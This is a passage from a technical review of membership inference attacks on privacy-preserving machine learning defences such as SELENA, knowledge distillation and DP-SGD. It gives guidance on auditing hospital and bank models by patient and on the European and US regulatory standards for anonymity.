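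Aerni and colleagues confirmed this by attacking Split-AI, the ensemble that produces SELENA's soft labels. When they queried it with the mislabelled image itself, the results were close to guessing, as Tang and colleagues' theorem predicts. The attack identified many more members when they queried with the most similar other image instead, and did about as well as the attack on the finished student.

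The 52.7% is close to the maximum possible in this experiment, because the attack works when the duplicate is also in the training data, and a coin flip decided whether it was. In a further test, the researchers gave the copies the same wrong labels and put them in every model's training data, and the TPR was 99.7%. They acknowledge that this version resembles poisoning, and they found no natural pair in CIFAR10 in which both images were mislabelled.

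Tang and colleagues considered similar records with different labels but judged them too rare to matter. Aerni and colleagues searched CIFAR10 and found several, including two closely matching birds, one of which is labelled "airplane". Even one such pair is a problem if the aim is to protect every person in the data.

The study did not include KCD or DMP. KCD probably has the same weakness, but worse, because if X and Y are in different parts, the only teacher that labels Y has always trained on X. Grouping near-duplicates, as recommended earlier for both KCD and SELENA, should prevent this, but only for the pairs the defender finds.

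### How far the comparison goes

The DP-SGD models protected privacy better, but their test accuracies were 88% and 91%, while SELENA's was almost 93%. Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise further to close this gap, but accuracy reached only 91.8% and the canary TPR jumped to 63.2%. As they note, SELENA was more accurate than that model and leaked less, though they add that neither is suitable for critical uses.

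SELENA might improve further relative to DP-SGD if the defender dealt with duplicates first. Without duplicates, the attack TPR on mislabelled canaries was 13.8% for SELENA at about 93% accuracy and 9.5% for DP-SGD at 91%. The better choice then depends on whether about two points of accuracy are worth the extra leakage. A fairer test would also vary SELENA's settings, since leaving each record out of more sub-models lowers both accuracy and leakage.

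The comparison may also have disadvantaged RelaxLoss and HAMP. Following the original papers, the researchers trained both without altered copies of the images, which usually improve accuracy. The DP-SGD models used eight altered copies of each image, along with other recent improvements. With the same improvements, RelaxLoss and HAMP might have met the 88% requirement at stronger privacy settings. This seems unlikely to close a tenfold gap, but the study doesn't rule it out.

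A more basic objection is that mislabelled canaries are artificial, and that a defence should be judged by how well it protects the people actually in the data. The 20,000-model experiment answers much of this objection, because the most exposed natural images were just as exposed as the canaries, and some of them were also mislabelled. Hospital data contains similar errors, such as miscoded procedures. But the experiment used undefended models, and nobody has shown that natural records are as exposed as the canaries under each of the five defences.

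All of these experiments used CIFAR10, which is their largest limitation for a hospital. Some of the improvements to DP-SGD rely on flipping or shifting an image without changing its meaning. The yes/no features in Texas100 have no equivalent transformation, so those improvements would not help there. Low-noise DP-SGD may still beat distillation on hospital records, but a defender would have to test this.

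### Why a very large epsilon can still help

An ε of 3,558 gives no guarantee that is useful in practice, yet the model trained with it exposed only 2.7% of canaries. Even an ε of about 3.3 would allow that result, since *e*^3.3 × 0.1% is 2.7%. The two values of ε differ because of the assumptions the proof requires.

The differential privacy proof must hold for an attacker who sees the noisy update at every step, while the attacker in these tests saw only the finished model. It must also hold for the worst possible dataset and record, including cases that are rare in real data, such as a record whose clipped gradient has the maximum length at every step and points in a direction no other record shares.

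*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) offers another explanation. Differential privacy protects against an attacker who knows every other record in the training data. A practical attacker usually has only a general idea of the population, so the effect of one patient is mixed up with the effects of other patients who may or may not have been included. The paper defines a weaker guarantee, practical membership privacy, against attackers with this uncertainty.

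The explanation is sensible, but it can't account for Aerni and colleagues' results, in which DP-SGD did well even against an attacker who knew almost all of the other records. The attacker knew this much because the shadow models shared 49,500 training images with the target.

Clipping may provide much of the protection. The model with 91.1% accuracy used a noise multiplier of 0.00625, so one record's largest possible contribution to a training step was 160 times the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction. Noise that small can't hide a record in a single step, but clipping still stops a mislabelled image from having far more influence than the others. This is an inference from the settings, because the researchers did not test clipping without noise. They describe a theory of such "natural" leakage as an open problem.

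Models trained with large values of ε also resisted attacks in other studies. Chourasia and colleagues trained PATE students on CIFAR10 with ε from 229 to 141,923, and attack accuracy was little more than 51% at every value. Lu and colleagues used DP-LoRA with a nominal ε of about 8, and the attack on distilled language models did no better than guessing.

The evidence is mixed. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested a white-box attack on models trained with different values of ε. It warns that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted" and that differential privacy may work only when ε is small enough. Aerni and colleagues' least private model supports this warning. Increasing ε from 180 million to 1.1 billion raised the canary TPR from 9.5% to 63.2%, and a defender could not have predicted from those two ε values where the protection would fail.

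A defender who chooses a very large ε gives up the guarantee that sets differential privacy apart from the other defences. There is no longer a meaningful limit on attacks that nobody has invented yet, or on the risk to a patient who is more unusual than any canary. The protection is known only from tests on a particular dataset. Even the measured risk is not negligible, because DP-SGD greatly reduced how many canaries the attacker could identify, but the attacker could still be confident about those few. If half of the tested canaries are members, and an attack has a TPR of 2.7% and an FPR of 0.1%, about 96% of the canaries it flags are members.

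DP-SGD has a practical advantage because the same code can give a strong guarantee with a lot of noise or an untested reduction in risk with very little. A hospital can start with a small ε and raise it only until the model reaches the required accuracy.

### Retests in 2026

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) repeated one part of the study with new code. Its implementation of HAMP and the label-only attack gave the same TPR as the original study, 28.5% on mislabelled canaries at an FPR of 0.1%. This makes a coding error in the original unlikely, but confirms only the HAMP result. The paper also trained DP-SGD models with ε from 2 to 10 and estimated the privacy loss that attacks could demonstrate.

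*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* tests undefended models, RelaxLoss and DP-SGD on three datasets, using the same design of 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models. For DP-SGD it reports an estimated ε alongside the TPR, because audits that estimate ε usually cover only DP-SGD and cannot be compared directly with tests of other defences. Neither of these papers retests the distillation defences, SELENA and DFKD, so their figures come from one study.

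Choosing canaries is also still partly guesswork. Aerni and colleagues chose theirs by reasoning about each defence and trying several kinds, and they do not claim to have found the best. Jälkö and colleagues cite work by Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2026) that optimises canaries by computer instead. Better canaries can only raise the measured leakage, for DP-SGD as well as for the other defences.

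Jälkö and colleagues criticise the use of one threshold for many records. Their criticism applies here too, because Aerni and colleagues pooled the guesses about all canaries before setting the threshold. Pooling probably matters less than usual, since the canaries were designed to be about equally exposed, but it could change which of two defences with similar results ranks higher.

### An audit on the same lines

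The audit described under "Measuring the risk to individual records" finds out how exposed a typical patient is. A hospital can extend it to the worst cases, and to a comparison with DP-SGD, as follows:

1. **Set the accuracy the model must reach.** The hospital then tunes each candidate defence to leak as little as possible at that accuracy. If one defence is more accurate than the others, it should use the surplus to buy privacy before comparing them.
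2. **Train a DP-SGD model to the same accuracy.** The hospital tries different noise multipliers, batch sizes and clipping limits. If a small ε is accurate enough, the hospital gets a real guarantee and may not need distillation. Otherwise it raises ε and treats DP-SGD as one more untested defence. It should replace batch normalisation, a common network component that mixes information between records and so undermines clipping.
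3. **Design canaries for each defence.** Records with a random wrong procedure are a good start. For KCD and SELENA, each one also needs a near-duplicate with the correct procedure. If the defence groups similar records, some of the duplicates should differ by just enough to escape the grouping. The hospital should also try patients with very unusual combinations of diagnoses.
4. **Keep the canaries few and train enough models.** Aerni and colleagues' canaries made up 1% of the data. With 10,000 records, that is 100 canaries, so 64 models would give only about three false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%. Matching the study's 16 would take 320 models. At the speed Nakai and colleagues measured for SELENA on Texas100, this is about 39 hours on one graphics processor.
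5. **Adapt the attack.** If the defence changes the confidence vector, the hospital adds a label-only attack. If it plans to release the model file, it removes any step that a recipient could remove and attacks what is left. For distilled models, it also queries the records most similar to each canary.
6. **Compare the highest TPR found for each defence.** The hospital reports it with the number of false alarms, and states ε for DP-SGD even when it is too large to guarantee anything.

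The models trained for this audit contain deliberate errors, so the hospital should not release any of them. Instead, it retrains the chosen defence with the same settings on only the real records.

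## Medical and financial records

The experiments on KCD and SELENA split data by record, as if every record came from a different person. Hospitals and banks hold several records for many people, and the people who most need protection often belong to small groups. Both facts change how a defender should split the data and what an audit must measure.

### Splitting by person

Suppose a patient has three scans, and a hospital using KCD divides all its scans at random into five parts. Wherever the first scan goes, the second has a one-in-five chance of joining it, and so does the third. The chance that all three end up together is

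1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25

In the other 24 cases out of 25, the patient's three scans are not all in the same part, so each scan gets its soft label from a teacher that trained on at least one of the other two. This is the same problem that duplicates cause, but it affects almost every patient with several scans. Using ten parts instead of five raises the chance that a patient's three scans are separated from 96% to 99%.

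The other defences have the same weakness. If a hospital using DMP puts a random half of its scans in the reference dataset, there is a 75% chance that this patient has scans in both halves. With SELENA's usual settings, on average 8.4 of the ten sub-models that label one of the patient's scans have trained on at least one of the patient's other scans.

Keeping each patient's scans together, as recommended earlier for all three defences, prevents this. The hospital needs patient numbers to do that, so it should split the data before deleting them to de-identify the records.

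Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, measured how much training a model on one record affects its prediction on another from the same patient. They used electrocardiograms (ECGs), chest X-rays and emergency-department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on the older records of a random half of the patients. They then compared the models' predictions on later records, which no model had trained on.

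When a patient's older records were in the training data, most changes to later predictions were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points. In one ECG dataset, the effect was still detectable in some patients more than 25 years later. On the emergency-department data, training on a patient's older records significantly changed 2.25% of later predictions for a random forest, 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for logistic regression. Random forests are popular for this kind of data, so a hospital should not assume that an older, simpler method is safer.

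These results suggest that an attacker could use a later scan of the same person instead of the record the model trained on. They also suggest that splitting by scan could harm accuracy. When the models had trained on a patient's older records, their predictions shifted towards that patient's earlier state of health, so they missed more new conditions. If a KCD teacher trained on a patient's healthy scan and then labelled a later scan showing disease, its soft label could contain the same error.

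### Attacks on clinical models

Much the same team audited classifiers trained on seven clinical datasets in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
| FairVision | Images of the retina | 28,542 | 28,542 |
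| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown |
| PTB-XL | ECGs | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency-department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |

They trained 200 models on each dataset and compared the confidences of models trained with and without each record, as LiRA does. This gave an AUC for every record. A patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to identify the patient.

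The researchers trained each model on a random half of the patients. In early experiments, they had drawn random records instead, which understated the risk to patients with several similar records. This is probably because a model that leaves out one of a patient's three scans still has a 75% chance of training on at least one of the other two. If it does, its confidence in the missing scan is too high to show how it treats a non-member.

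The researchers took steps to prevent overfitting, and across all records the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a few highly exposed patients, and larger models exposed more of them. On the skin photographs, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 95% was zero for the smallest model, one in 1,000 for a mid-sized one and one in ten for the most accurate one. This dataset has no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each photograph as a separate patient.

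Knolle and colleagues call an AUC of 95% near-perfect, which is generous. If the attack's scores for members and non-members follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 95% corresponds to a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%, and only 22% at an FPR of 0.1%. The AUC may also be too high, because all 200 models were trained on patients from one fixed pool. If the correction by Jälkö and colleagues applied in full, the true AUC would be about 88% and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would be about 7%, which is still about 70 times the rate from guessing.

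An attacker may not need a patient's whole record. The emergency-department models use 64 features, but some patients remained highly exposed when the attacker had only 20, covering age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. For some heart patients, one of the 12 ECG signals was enough. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a similar test for large models of health records, in which the attacker has only part of a patient's history.

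The audit also includes an attack on two public chest X-ray models. The attacker used RMIA with a third public model as the only shadow model, so the attack required no training. It reached AUCs of 61% and 65%. However, the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so the attack may have succeeded partly by recognising the hospital. Knolle and colleagues reply that a real attacker would face the same mixture. This reasonably describes the threat, but it doesn't establish how much these models reveal about individual patients.

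A hospital that generates scans to use as reference data also needs to test the generator with membership inference attacks. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that attacks based on how well a model reconstructs an image work poorly on medical scans, because some scans are harder to reconstruct whether or not the model trained on them. It proposes an attack that adjusts for how hard each scan is to reconstruct.

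### Which patients are most exposed

In the audit, Knolle and colleagues compared the most exposed 1% of records in each dataset with the whole dataset. The table shows how overrepresented some groups were in that 1%.

| Dataset | Group | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| EMBED | Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer | 1,179% |
| EMBED | Extremely dense breasts | 755% |
| EMBED | Almost entirely fatty breasts | 90% |
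| EMBED | Benign findings | 60% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Patients with Medicaid insurance | 126% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Black patients | 31% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Patients with cancer | 18% |

Mammograms with suspicious findings were about 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset. The EMBED models learned to predict only breast density and never received tumour labels. A hospital therefore can't identify every vulnerable group from the classes its model predicts.

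The largest excesses were mostly in groups that supplied less than 20% of a dataset's records, but the correlation between group size and exposure was only weak to moderate. Differences in breast density probably also affect the comparison of racial groups in EMBED. The analysis counts records rather than patients, and EMBED has about 18 mammograms per patient, so a few exposed women could account for many of the records in the top 1%. The statistical tests treat those records as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

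An auditor should report the TPR and the number of patients separately for each group that matters. For small groups, the auditor will need to combine results from many retrained models and calculate confidence intervals using the number of patients rather than the number of scans.

### Small datasets and rare classes

Each person has more influence on a model trained on fewer people. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tested image classifiers pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tuned on a small one. In one experiment, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified a median of 84% of the training images when there were eight per class and 54% when there were 16. The older ML-Leaks attack identified only 7% and 1%, so a hospital that used it to test a model could miss nearly all of the leakage.

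A pretrained model can therefore make a small dataset usable without making it private. The most exposed model in the audit of skin photographs was also pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary images.

Splitting by person makes rare classes harder to handle. Suppose a hospital has 12 scans of a rare disease, all from two patients. Spreading the scans across KCD's five parts would look balanced but would put each patient's scans in several parts. Keeping each patient's scans together leaves at most two parts with examples of the disease. The teacher that labels one patient's scans then learns the disease only from the other patient. If both patients land in the same part, the teacher that labels their scans trains on no examples of the disease.

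The hospital should count patients rather than scans when it decides whether a class is large enough to include. It should first spread the patients with the rarest conditions across different parts of the data, then distribute everyone else.

### What Texas100 can stand for

Texas100 is a reasonable stand-in for a table of diagnosis codes with thousands of yes/no columns, many possible outcomes and only about 100 training records per outcome. Undefended models overfit it badly, as they might on a hospital's own data. A hospital has good reason to doubt a defence that fails on Texas100.

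Success on Texas100 is limited evidence that a defence would protect medical records in general. The dataset includes only the 100 most common procedures, which leaves out the rare classes that would be hardest to protect. It also has no images, laboratory values or sequences of measurements. Chourasia and colleagues split it at random by record, and each record is one hospital stay, so their results don't show how well the defence protects a patient with several stays.

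PATE's experiment on the Diabetes dataset also tests distillation on hospital records, but on a much simpler task. The audit by Knolle and colleagues tested differential privacy, not distillation. A hospital planning to use KCD or SELENA on scans will have to rely mainly on its own audit.

### Credit and transaction data

Membership can be sensitive in finance too. If a bank trains a model only on customers who defaulted, identifying someone as a member reveals that they defaulted. Banks also tend to hold more records per person than hospitals do. If a bank randomly assigns each record to one of five parts, the chance that a customer's 12 monthly statements all land in the same part is about one in 49 million.

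Purchase100 is the usual benchmark for transaction data. It represents each shopper by a single list of products, without amounts, dates or repeated records. Its classes are clusters computed from those same purchases. A loan default, however, may depend on an illness or a lost job that the bank's data doesn't include. A credit model would have to memorise such defaults to predict them, so it could expose those customers more than the Purchase100 results suggest.

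Khalil and colleagues compared several defences on Purchase100:

| Training | Test accuracy | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.5% | 13.9% |
| Penalty on large parameters, with 25% of units switched off | 87.1% | 3.7% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2.38 | 61.2% | 0.7% |

Differential privacy reduced accuracy by 26 points, while the measures against overfitting removed almost three-quarters of the attacker's advantage while barely reducing accuracy. But the attacks were simple thresholds on loss and entropy, which are poor at finding the few customers most at risk.

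*BCFL-DAI-PUB* describes a system for training credit-risk models across several institutions and tests it with the loss-threshold attack. It treats an advantage of 5% or less as a negligible risk. This is a poor standard for a bank, because an attack that correctly identified 1,000 of 20,000 borrowers with no false positives would have an advantage of exactly 5%. The paper also calls the loss threshold one of the strongest attacks, but in tests by Carlini and colleagues it identified almost no members at a low false-positive rate. A bank should test with LiRA and draw its training sets by customer.

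### What differential privacy costs in medicine

How much differential privacy reduces a model's performance depends on whether the guarantee covers a record or a patient. Developers usually choose records because this is simpler. For a patient with 18 mammograms in the EMBED dataset, a record-level ε of 1 then becomes a patient-level ε of 18. In the audit, the attack's AUC for some patients exceeded the limit that an ε of 1 sets for a single record.

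Knolle and colleagues' study of later records compared record-level and patient-level guarantees on two ECG datasets. With a record-level ε of 1, training on a patient's older ECGs still significantly changed predictions on a substantial share of later ones. With patient-level guarantees, it changed at most two later predictions at any ε, even 1,000. However, at an ε of 1,000, the models in one dataset still treated 74,070 training records detectably differently, so a large patient-level ε does not rule out membership inference.

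Test performance fell as ε got smaller. Under the patient-level guarantee, part of the loss came from keeping only each patient's latest training record. Doing the same on EMBED would discard about 95% of the mammograms. Clipping one combined gradient per patient avoids discarding records, so the researchers' results probably overstate how much patient-level privacy reduces performance.

Evidence from other medical work is mixed on how much privacy protection reduces performance. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023) found that the performance loss disappeared at very large values of ε, which still prevented attackers from reconstructing the training images. But preventing reconstruction is easier than hiding membership. The same study found that strong privacy could stop a model from learning to outline tumours well when the dataset was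 small. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic, and cite recent work in which strong guarantees reduced accuracy only slightly.

Clipping is likely to reduce accuracy more for small groups than for the average patient, because it most restricts the records that a model fits badly, and many of those come from patients unlike the majority. Overall accuracy could easily hide this loss. If a group makes up 2% of patients and the model becomes 20 points less accurate for them, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. A hospital should compare accuracy for each group before and after adding any defence, including distillation, since KCD's teachers tend to mislabel outliers.

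### What regulators ask

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so a hospital's duties depend partly on whether its model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even if nobody designed it to reveal that data. Authorities must judge each case. They should accept a claim of anonymity only with sufficient evidence that, using reasonable means:

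- nobody can extract personal data about the training records from the model; and
- the model's answers to queries do not relate to the people whose data trained it.

According to the EDPB's opinion, an attacker might achieve membership inference in realistic scenarios. Mondaq's legal summary, *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection*, explains that the likelihood of extracting personal data must be "insignificant", taking such attacks into account. EDPB staff confirmed in a webinar (EDPB, 2025) that the GDPR does not apply to an anonymised model, "but the bar is high".

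Under the opinion, authorities are to use the latest guidance on anonymisation. The EDPB published a new draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), in July 2026. Comments are due by 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ.

The draft defines a record as everything in the data known to relate to the same individual, so a patient's three scans are one record. This supports splitting and auditing by person. Anonymisation may protect some people more than others, but the draft requires the likelihood of identifying any of them to be insignificant, which a low average TPR can't establish.

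One of the draft's three tests is whether someone could draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual. An assessor can check this by comparing what they can infer from data produced with and without that person's records. An inference that works only with the records depends on that person, while one that also works without them reflects a general pattern and does not fail the test. LiRA makes the same comparison for models, and differential privacy limits how much the two cases can differ.

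Failing a test does not automatically make the data personal, but it requires further analysis. Whether the data is personal can also depend on who holds it. An insurer with its own claims records could identify people whom a research institute could not, so a hospital should audit against the best-informed recipient it expects. If the model is anonymous for the recipient but not for the hospital, the hospital must still treat its own copy as personal data.

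None of this gives the hospital a numerical target. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that TPR at a low FPR fits the GDPR's concern with means that are "reasonably likely" to identify someone. This metric is a sensible measure of confident identification, but the draft requires protecting everyone, so results on the most exposed patients are also needed. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act sets no threshold for membership inference either.

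Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a hospital can de-identify data in two ways. It can have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small, or it can remove 18 kinds of identifier, provided it has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that evidence that a model links records to individuals could undermine the second option, though the law is unsettled. A hospital whose audit finds exposed patients should therefore take legal advice before it releases the model.
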